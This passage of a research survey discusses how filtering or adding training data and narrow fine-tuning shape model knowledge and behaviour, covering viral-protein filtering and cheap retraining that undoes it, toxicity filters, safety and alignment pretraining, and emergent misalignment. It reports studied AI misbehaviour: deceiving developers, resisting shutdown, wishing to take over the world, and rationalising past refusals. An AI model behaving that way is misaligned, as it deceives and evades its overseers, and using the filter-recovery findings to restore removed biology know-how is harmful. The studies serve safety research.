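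The ESM-2 models give an idea of how large the error could be. On a large validation set, the 650-million-parameter model with the strictest filter had a loss 0.36 higher on viral proteins than on other proteins. The unfiltered model's loss was also higher on viral proteins, by 0.215 (2.189 against 1.974). The filter therefore caused only about 40% of the gap, and the rest arose because viral proteins are harder for ESM-2 to predict even without filtering. Someone who had only the filtered model might attribute the whole gap to the filter.

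BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that when people prompted Evo 2 for human-infecting viruses, it produced only random DNA. Evo 2 evidently generates output even on subjects it hasn't learned, like the medical models that attributed botulism to bullying. An unfiltered model might also have failed to produce DNA for a working virus, so this result doesn't measure the effect of the omission either.

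Two groups have tested whether the ability Evo 2 lost through the omission can be restored. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Evo 2, found that further training could restore some of the missing predictive ability, though on one task the result was only modestly better than chance. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), Wei, Siegel and Henderson concluded that relevant knowledge may persist in the model and that common techniques can recover it. If the excluded genomes really were absent from the training data, any such knowledge must come from the remaining sequences, and the ESM-2 results suggest that relatives of the excluded viruses are a likely source. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, neither group could determine what fraction of the lost ability had returned.

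ESM3-open is the downloadable version of ESM3, a later protein model. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model built for viruses, reports that ESM3-open's developers filtered its training data to remove viral sequences and select agents, which are pathogens and toxins under special legal control in the United States. Maiwald and colleagues report that the omission made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations and changed little elsewhere. Their own ESM-2 results show the same pattern. Developers can also restrict what users submit to a model. The public web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, does not accept certain viral proteins, but this restriction removes nothing from the model itself.

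### What developers disclose about language models

Outsiders know much less about what is missing from released language models. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some developers reported filtering their training data for safety, citing the model card for OpenAI's downloadable language model gpt-oss as an example. None of those developers had described how their filters worked, though some may have published more since. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering for dangerous knowledge a widely used technique in production models and cite the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. The Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues covers experimental models, so it doesn't show what Anthropic removed from the training data of any released Claude model.

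If a developer says only that it filtered out dangerous biology, readers can't tell how much other material it removed. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist deleted about nine times as many web documents as their two-step filter, including a lot of ordinary medical writing, yet the developer's statement would be true of either method. A hospital choosing a model would want to know which kind of filter was used and, ideally, how the model scored on medicine compared with an unfiltered version.

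A useful disclosure would include, at a minimum, the developer's definition of the removed subject, the amount of text the filter deleted, and the filter's false positive and false negative rates. Scores on adjacent subjects would also help, but only with a baseline for comparison. Developers may have reasons to withhold some details, since a full list of blocked terms could reveal what they consider dangerous, but those reasons don't apply to the share of text deleted or to scores in college biology.

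### Comparing models that have no unfiltered twin

Without these details, outsiders can only compare one released model with another. If gpt-oss answered virology questions worse than another company's model of the same size, the filter might be the cause. But the other model might instead have trained on more text or more scientific papers, or be better at multiple-choice questions.

Such differences can be as large as the effect of a filter. Filtering lowered the scores of otherwise identical models by about 12 points on O'Brien and colleagues' test with the answer options hidden. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores about 10 points higher than Gemma 3 4B on the same test. These two models differ in size, design and training data, and possibly in what their developers filtered out. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much each difference contributes to the gap.

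*ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark for DNA models on viral tasks, groups released models by whether their training data covered viruses broadly, covered only viruses that infect bacteria, or left viruses out. This is useful to someone choosing a model for work on viruses. But the groups also differ in ways unrelated to viruses, so a difference in their performance doesn't measure what the viral data contributed.

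One partial remedy is to compare models subject by subject instead of by overall score. If a model matches its competitors in chemistry and physics but falls far behind in virology, a general lack of ability can't explain the gap, and it is reasonable to suspect that its training data was filtered. The gap isn't proof, because the competitors may have trained on unusually large amounts of biology. The method also works only for subjects that have been tested.

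A chat model may also refuse a virology question whether or not it could answer it correctly, so a refusal doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. For downloadable models, further training on unrelated text can help distinguish the two cases, because in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment it restored only knowledge that had been suppressed.

The protein results suggest some caution in interpreting that test. Maiwald and colleagues gave their largest filtered model further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had not excluded. Its correlation on the held-out viral experiments rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. Nothing had been suppressed in this model. It probably became better at predicting mutations in general, and some of that improvement carried over to viruses. The unfiltered model also improved with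 the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Partial recovery after harmless training can therefore come from transfer, and measuring the remaining gap requires a comparison with an unfiltered model given the same training.

### Why relearning looks cheaper in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered ESM-2 models on the missing viral proteins, and the models recovered nearly all of their lost performance. They put the computing cost for the largest model at $47 to $79, and conclude that filtering alone is not a durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered language models as resistant to 10,000 steps of retraining, which sounds like a much stronger defence.

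The two results involved similar amounts of computation. O'Brien and colleagues' longest retraining run took about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. The largest protein model took between 14 and 24. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run on the language model would cost about 50 dollars. They treat it as enough to undo the filter, while O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood that much retraining. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, undoing the filter would cost at least 50 dollars.

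The larger difference between protein models and language models is the cost of the data. The missing viral sequences are mostly public, already in the right format, and labelled by virus. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding and preparing them out of their estimate, which is reasonable for proteins, but they warn that it may not be for other kinds of data. Good text on weapons-related biology is much harder to assemble, so computing could be a small part of the total cost for language models.

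The studies also define recovery differently. The protein team counts a model as recovered when its average score matches that of the unfiltered model of the same size. The model is both trained and tested on strings of amino acids, so it doesn't have to transfer knowledge from one format to another. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on scientific text and then asked them questions, which is a harder test of whether the knowledge has returned. An average score can also recover before the scores on all the individual experiments do. At the end of retraining, the protein model still scored below the unfiltered model on a few of the viral experiments, by up to 0.136 in correlation.

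Retraining the 650-million-parameter models until they recovered on viruses also raised their loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. This increase was larger than the one caused by the original filtering, but small compared with the gap in viral performance that retraining closed. A developer who restores a removed subject for trusted users should therefore retest the model on other subjects.

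Recovery on hidden letters took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs for the two smallest protein models and 14 or more for the largest. This is only partly because larger models use more compute to process each token. They also needed more tokens because filtering had left them with more to recover, although they learned faster from each step of retraining.

This result may be compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, although the two seem to conflict. Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on much more text, while every ESM-2 model trained on the same amount of data. If the retraining needed grows with model size, but more slowly than the original training did in Rathi and Radford's study, it would be a shrinking share of the original training in their study and a growing share for ESM-2.

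Maiwald and colleagues think the rising cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about 8,000 dollars. They consider it more promising to control access to the models or to the data needed for retraining. Their finding that a model needs data from the same virus family supports controlling the data, at least when it isn't already public.

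## Removing toxic or misaligned text instead of facts

An insult may have neither the organism labels that identify viral proteins nor the distinctive vocabulary that helps a classifier find medical writing. "People like you never learn" uses only common words, and a model trained only on novels and school reports could produce it. Developers have nevertheless filtered text for years based on how it is written. The original C4, a cleaned-up web crawl, left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" material from the pretraining text, although Beam's developers also trained a separate model for safety and merged what it had learned into the final one.

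### What toxicity filters cost

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered training data for toxicity with Perspective, a tool that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums. Perspective rates from 0 to 1 how likely a document is to be toxic, meaning profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. The team deleted every document above a threshold and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest, repeating this for several thresholds. They then measured how often each model continued a prompt in a toxic way and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it recognised toxic text.

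The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at recognising toxicity, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to moderate a forum. A reverse filter that deleted the least toxic documents gave the best recognition on every test set. The fall in toxic output may be somewhat overstated, because Perspective was used both to filter the training text and to score the output. If it fails to detect some kind of veiled hostility, that hostility passes the filter and isn't counted in the test.

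The filters also changed scores on ordinary question answering, by different amounts for different kinds of text. These are the percentage changes from the unfiltered model:

| Filter on C4 | Text left | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Average of all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +0.4 | −1.4 | +3.8 | +0.7 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| Toxic text removed, threshold 0.95 | 98% | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
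| Toxic text removed, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −2.1 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −2.9 | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| Toxic text removed, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −3.8 | −4.4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.3 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter deleted 39% of the text, so some of the loss may come from having less text to train on, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But the average rose when the reverse filter deleted 8%, and fell by 0.7% when an ordinary filter deleted only 5%. Differences this small could be noise. If they are real, the effect depends on which text the filter removes as well as how much.

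One reason may be that toxic documents are often well written. In the Pile, books had more profane and sexual content than any other source, and they also scored high for quality. When the team left out books, which made up about 7% of the training text, the model's toxic output fell by about 6%, its recognition of toxicity by about 1% and its question answering by 2.7%. A filter for toxic language can therefore remove novels, and with them whatever else the model would have learned from them. The losses don't follow an obvious pattern, though. Performance on academic questions hardly fell, and Longpre and colleagues found that the characteristics of the text did not predict the effects of filtering.

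### Adding toxic text on purpose

If a model needs exposure to toxic text to recognise it, more exposure might make the model easier to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training one-billion-parameter models on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points.

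They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. They also tried two kinds of fine-tuning: ordinary fine-tuning on sample conversations, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from one of two sets of prompts. The loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text:

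| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

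Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments it was less toxic, though only slightly after ordinary fine-tuning. With steering, the benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan text and shrank at higher proportions.

The strong-steering row makes the result look better than it is, because that model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. A fairer comparison is between medium steering on the 4chan model and strong steering on the clean one, since their losses are nearly equal. The 4chan model is then much less toxic on the prompts in the table (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the second set (14.3 against 13.3). Preference training gives stronger evidence, because it raised both models' losses by the same amount and the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets of prompts (13.0 against 29.7 on the second).

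Li and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of what they call entanglement. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, moving the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from informality. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only 3 units away from informality. In a toy network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the team added examples of it.

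The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Simple classifiers detected toxicity about one percentage point better, on average, from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan text than from that of the clean model. Li and colleagues also tested 200 prompts designed to break through a model's safeguards. With strong steering, the prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be chance. 4chan text also adds conversation as well as abuse, and a third set of models trained with the same amount of polite forum chat would show which of the two helped.

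### Filtering followed by safety training

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, looked at a broader range of harmful requests, including fraud and hacking. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. All the models then had safety training that included examples of refusals, after which they rarely complied with harmful requests.

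The differences appeared after one more step. The team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, the school word problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and counted how often each model complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Compliance after training on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
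| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus essays on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The rewriting kept the information but added context. For example, it turned a web page showing an old postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Tagging harmful text with warnings during pretraining, and having the model avoid continuations likely to lead to a warning tag, lowered the rate to 8.4%.

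Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest text did worst because its training data contained no unsafe patterns, so it hadn't learned how to respond to them. That may be right, but the safest text is also a narrower selection in other ways, and the rise is only five points. The safer conclusion is that filtering alone didn't help. The large improvements came from text the team added.

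O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, both already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two had similar general abilities. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of the unwanted behaviour, apparently because it copied the pattern more readily. Circuit breaking, the fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activity on harmful text, protected both models. The team cautions that results from models this small may not hold for much larger ones.

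### Why facts and manners might respond differently

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, as do Li and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their results don't fit this idea, because their filtered models knew little about weapons-related biology and so were harder to misuse. They suggest that the idea holds only for propensities, and that filtering can still remove precise knowledge found in few documents.

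The frequency counts described earlier support the part about knowledge. The part about propensities rests on a less even comparison, because the two kinds of experiment count different things as failure. The biology tests ask whether an answer is correct, while tests of harmful requests depend largely on whether the model tries to help. By that second standard, filtering out medicine failed too, since the filtered models went on answering medical questions, however badly. So a filter can remove what a model needs to give a correct answer and leave its readiness to answer untouched. (O'Brien and colleagues' grader for the harmful requests considered both the attempt and its success, which narrows the difference between the tests but doesn't remove it.)

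In a parallel case from image generation, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports on a model trained only on 769,000 images that four separate judges had all rated safe. On the study's test prompts, 13.8% of the model's output was still unsafe. Using only one of the judges to select the same number of images raised this to just 15.3%. The paper attributes the unsafe output to the model combining elements that are harmless individually. Deleting every unsafe example doesn't prevent this, just as deleting every insult from a text leaves the words needed to form new ones. Fine-tuning on images that all four judges considered safe then raised the unsafe share in every version tested.

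Rathi and Radford's explanation is instead about later training, when unfamiliar words help a filtered model learn which medical questions to refuse. A toxic sentence gives it no such signal. The model has read "people", "like", "you", "never" and "learn" thousands of times, just not combined into an insult. It must therefore judge the meaning of the whole sentence, but the filter has removed the examples that would have taught it to do that.

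The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for slurs. A slur is a manner of speaking, so by O'Brien and colleagues' account, filtering out slurs shouldn't stop a model from being hostile in other words. A slur is also a distinctive word that a filter can catch, so by Rathi and Radford's account, a model that has never trained on slurs should learn quite easily to refuse requests containing them. A developer who tested refusals only on text with slurs might then conclude that filtering toxicity makes refusals easier to teach, which could be wrong for veiled hostility.

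### Fraud as a mixed case

Fraud involves both facts and manner. None of these teams filtered out fraud as a separate subject, so the discussion below is an inference from their explanations, not an experimental result.

Suppose a developer removes all text about fraud. Details of a particular scheme, such as which weakness in a company's refund process it exploited, may appear in only a few court reports and news stories, so a thorough filter should remove this knowledge, as it did with virology. But a fraudulent letter also has to sound trustworthy and hurry the reader, and a model can learn that from advertisements, charity appeals and ordinary letters from banks. The filtered model would probably still write a convincing letter if the user supplied the facts.

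Refusal would be harder to teach than in medicine. Requests for fake and real bank messages use the same words, so the model couldn't rely on unfamiliar vocabulary to tell them apart and might refuse both or write both. The filter would probably also have deleted consumer advice on spotting scams, so the model might be worse at telling a customer whether an email was genuine, much as Longpre and colleagues' filtered models became worse at recognising toxicity.

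Persuasion is even harder to remove by filtering because it depends on fewer rare facts. A filter would have to delete sermons, political speeches and much fiction before a model became noticeably less persuasive. An experiment could check these predictions by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model separate tests on details of known schemes, persuasive writing and spotting scams, and then giving both models the same refusal training. A single "fraud" score would average a large gap in factual knowledge with perhaps no gap in writing ability.

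### Text about AI that misbehaves

Training data also includes text about AI systems, such as science fiction in which they deceive people and research papers warning that real ones might. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. Their definition of misaligned behaviour includes deceiving developers, seeking power and resisting shutdown. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered one was O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model with a different final stage of training.

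For the filtered model, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other non-human minds. This deleted 9.3% of the web documents, so they repeated some of the remaining text to make up the length. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents equal to about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

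The team tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios addressed to an AI assistant, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second:

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
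|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked options at random would score 50%. So the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for the aligned option, and the model trained with bad examples had no preference, which is different from preferring the misaligned option. The bad examples also had no effect in situations they didn't cover. The good examples did have an effect in such situations, though the team used the same language model to write both groups of questions, in the same two-option format.

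Filtering alone cut misaligned choices by about a third on the first group and nearly half on the second, so it can change a propensity. This may be because the propensity is tied to a subject. Text about AI has its own vocabulary, which a blocklist can find, while rudeness turns up in text on every subject. Alternatively, the filtered model may have lacked knowledge. Tice and colleagues think it probably didn't know what reasons an AI system might have to deceive anyone, in which case it may have just picked the option that sounded more respectable. The advantage might then disappear if a user supplied those reasons in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing biology. The scenarios were too short to test this.

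The good examples often showed an AI system considering the harmful action and rejecting it, so the model learned about the action and the refusal together. This resembles Maini and colleagues' approach of rewriting harmful text. In both studies, adding text worked better than removing it.

The differences partly persisted after all four models had the same instruction and safety fine-tuning. When a prompt then asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model trained on more bad text can be easier to correct. But some versions given the bad examples only late in training stayed worse.

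Good examples also worked when they were introduced late. A model that saw them only in an extra stage at the end, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw them throughout (both without the special prompt). *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which builds on Maini and colleagues' work, found instead that starting early was better. Models that saw the safety data from the beginning, or from 20% of the way through, were safest after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The two studies measure different skills, and choosing the better of two described actions may be easier to teach late than refusing harmful requests in a way that survives further training.

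Tice and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% for the unfiltered model to 48% with filtering and to between 45% and 47% with good examples added. Some individual losses were larger. Adding the examples late lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%, a relative score of 0.79. Adding them throughout lowered PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. Since PIQA questions have two options, the model kept less than a third of its margin above guessing. The team trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also suggest that almost any addition would lower the scores, because their web text had been selected to improve results on several of these benchmarks.

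They also acknowledge that the models were far smaller than commercial ones, had no reinforcement learning, and only chose between described actions without carrying any out. The team has released the models and data so others can test them in more realistic settings. In the team's further tests, the effect of the good examples persisted after harmless fine-tuning but did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

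## Fine-tuning in one area and its effects in others

Developers often fine-tune a model on one subject, and people then use it for many others. The fine-tuning can change the model's skill in those other subjects, as when training on mathematics makes it better or worse at chemistry. It can also change the model's behaviour, as when a model trained to give reckless advice about money starts giving reckless advice about health. Researchers test these effects separately, and results for one poorly predict results for the other.

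### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Researchers often use mathematics in experiments on skill because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 downloadable models that did well on mathematics. For most of them, the improvement had not carried over to other subjects. The training method was a better predictor of whether it had than the model's size or design. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers, which in these experiments came from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost some.

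Those models differed in many other ways, so the team also trained one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, by each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind:

| Tests | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, coding, planning and healthcare exams | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
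| Conversation, following instructions and similar tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for the reinforcement-learning model in the second row, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

The supervised model seems to have learned the writing style of its examples along with the mathematics. When asked for a resignation email, it used 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, including repeated uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model trained on its own answers used 14 such tokens. Training a model on its own answers is less likely to change how it writes, which may be why this model lost less ability in other areas.

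Some of these gains and losses reflect answer format more than ability. Before training, the model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, a planning test, although guessing would normally earn more than that on multiple-choice questions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.3% for the same untrained model. With that figure, the starting average in the second row would be about 41%, and the gains would shrink from 15 points to 4 for supervised training and from 21 to 10 for reinforcement learning. The losses have a similar problem. In the 2026 study, the supervised models scored exactly 0% on HaluEval, which asks whether a statement is factual or made up. Random guesses should get some of these right, so the models were probably not answering in a form that the scoring program could read. That is still a failure for anyone who needs a plain yes or no, but it doesn't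 show that the models could no longer tell fact from fiction.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in an index, which such a test can distort:

transfer index = (average relative gain in other subjects ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

One supervised version of the model, trained on short answers without long reasoning, has an index of 741 for other reasoning subjects, even though it got worse on two of the four tests. Nearly all of the index comes from ACPBench, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. An index above zero therefore doesn't mean that a model improved on every test.

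### When supervised training does carry over

Huan and colleagues' supervised model went through its examples one and a half times. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the result with a single pass over about 20,000 problems, then continued for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and in most cases ended above where they began. The answers were longest when the scores were lowest, as if the model had learned to write at length before it learned to reason. Repetition also mattered more than variety. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, 2,500 problems seen eight times gave 59.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while 20,000 problems seen once gave 46.8%.

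The team then changed what the examples contained. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Training examples | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same answers without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
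| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

In the game, the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Training on it improved performance in science and programming, although the game contains neither. The examples show a model trying something, checking it and going back, which is useful in many subjects. The improvement depended on the model's starting ability. A version with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the mathematics examples gained little or got worse on every test.

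Other experiments also suggest that methods carry over better than topics. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training on problems that share the test's method with training on problems that share its topic. It reports that training on the same method gave higher scores in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one design and 14.3 in the other, although the same-topic problems looked more like the test. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles raised the share of very hard mathematics problems it solved in at least one of 32 attempts from 16% to 36%.

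### Why the same training helps one subject and hurts another

Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve other skills. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had used. On a test of using software tools, Gemma's score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while Qwen's fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

They explain such results by separating a model's choice of strategy from how well it carries the strategy out. Training makes the strategies that solved the training problems more likely, and some of that preference spills over to other problems. With a single training problem, the probability of choosing a strategy on a new problem is proportional to

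(its original probability on the new problem) × (its new probability ÷ its old probability on the training problem)^c

where c measures how much the model's internal representations of the two problems overlap. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose algebra or trial and error, and training on one problem raises algebra to 90%. The ratios are then 1.8 for algebra and 0.2 for trial and error. On a new problem with c = 0.5, where the model also started at 50% for each, algebra rises to 75% and trial and error falls to 25%. If the new problem needs algebra, training has helped. If it needs trial and error, the model is now half as likely to start correctly, although it has forgotten nothing about how to do it.

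The formula assumes that the internal representations stay fixed, but they change in real training. The team still found signs of narrowing. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in Qwen's answers fell from 3.24 per question to 2.66 after training. Training did more than remove strategies, since about 13% of the trained model's answers used one that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

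The starting model also affects how large the transfer looks. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they came from. Accuracy rose by 2.87 points on the subjects in the training data and fell by 3.19 points on others. In the team's own training runs, training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither did much for law, finance and medicine. Different starting models could explain the apparent conflict with Huan and colleagues' result. Hu and colleagues chose models whose predecessors could already follow instructions, while Huan and colleagues started from a model straight out of pretraining, which could gain in many subjects at once by learning to answer questions properly.

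The effects of fine-tuning may also depend on what was in the pretraining data. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 examples from one of six subjects at a time. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved even when the examples came from another subject. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved mainly when the examples came from the same subject. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller model. Its mathematics performance improved after training on any of four subjects, but its performance on logic and puzzles barely changed without training data from those subjects.

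Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that the first three subjects gained so easily because pretraining had covered them heavily, and any reasoning practice helped the model use what it already knew. If so, a subject removed by a filter should, like the logic puzzles, gain little from training in other subjects. But the subjects also differ in difficulty, and the team found that even within mathematics and coding, hard tests gained less from training in other subjects. Training a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same mathematics problems would distinguish between the two explanations.

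### Bad advice in one subject, bad behaviour in others

Behaviour learned from training examples can appear in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues drew attention to this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that weren't about code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In later experiments of the same kind, models have recommended self-harm or expressed a wish to take over the world.

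*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces the result and extends it to eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each subject, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers caused a similar amount of misalignment whichever subject they came from, and more than training on insecure code did. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. The researchers acknowledge that the difference from code may come from how they generated the answers. This may also partly explain why the eight subjects gave similar results, since one model wrote all the examples from the same instructions.

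With other data, misalignment spreads much less evenly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models, made by training Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on each of three sets of bad advice from Turner and colleagues, covering risky investments, dangerous sports and medicine. Only Qwen trained on the financial advice became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time, plus or minus 8 points. Half of every model's training data was ordinary conversation, which the paper says suppressed the effect. That could explain why most of the models did not become significantly misaligned, but not why the financial advice had a significant effect on Qwen when the medical advice did not.

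The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the GPT-4o result and then tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, collecting over a million answers. The broad misbehaviour appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping earlier. With medical training data instead of code, larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.90 with size). The narrow lesson and the broad effect were also harder to separate, plausibly because a model that learns to give false medical advice has already learned something about giving false answers. Stopping early still prevented a spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

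The type of task may affect how misalignment spreads as much as the subject does. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that combine different subjects with different tasks, such as tutoring and giving critiques. Misalignment spread broadly but was usually strongest when the test used the same task as the training. A model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject was also a bad tutor in others, and a much worse one than a model trained to give bad critiques. This resembles the finding in mathematics that a shared method transfers better than a shared topic.

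The choice of task mattered less for correcting the behaviour. In most cases, fine-tuning on good answers for any of the tasks brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. A developer may therefore be able to repair a model without knowing what caused the misalignment.

Training on data that contains no bad advice can still make a model less safe. Ren and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems with long reasoning made it more likely to answer harmful requests. Training on the same problems and final answers without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect. After training with the long reasoning, 67.3% of the model's responses to harmful requests included a justification for helping, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". The figure was 31.0% after training without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training. The team suggests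 that the model had learned to keep looking for a way round obstacles, and had come to treat its own refusal as one.

### Unlearning refusals in one area

A developer may want a model to refuse less in one area. For example, a security company may need help testing its own systems. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried to do this without affecting other areas. They collected requests that a model refused and trained it to make those refusals less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. The training pushed the model less strongly as the refusals became rarer.

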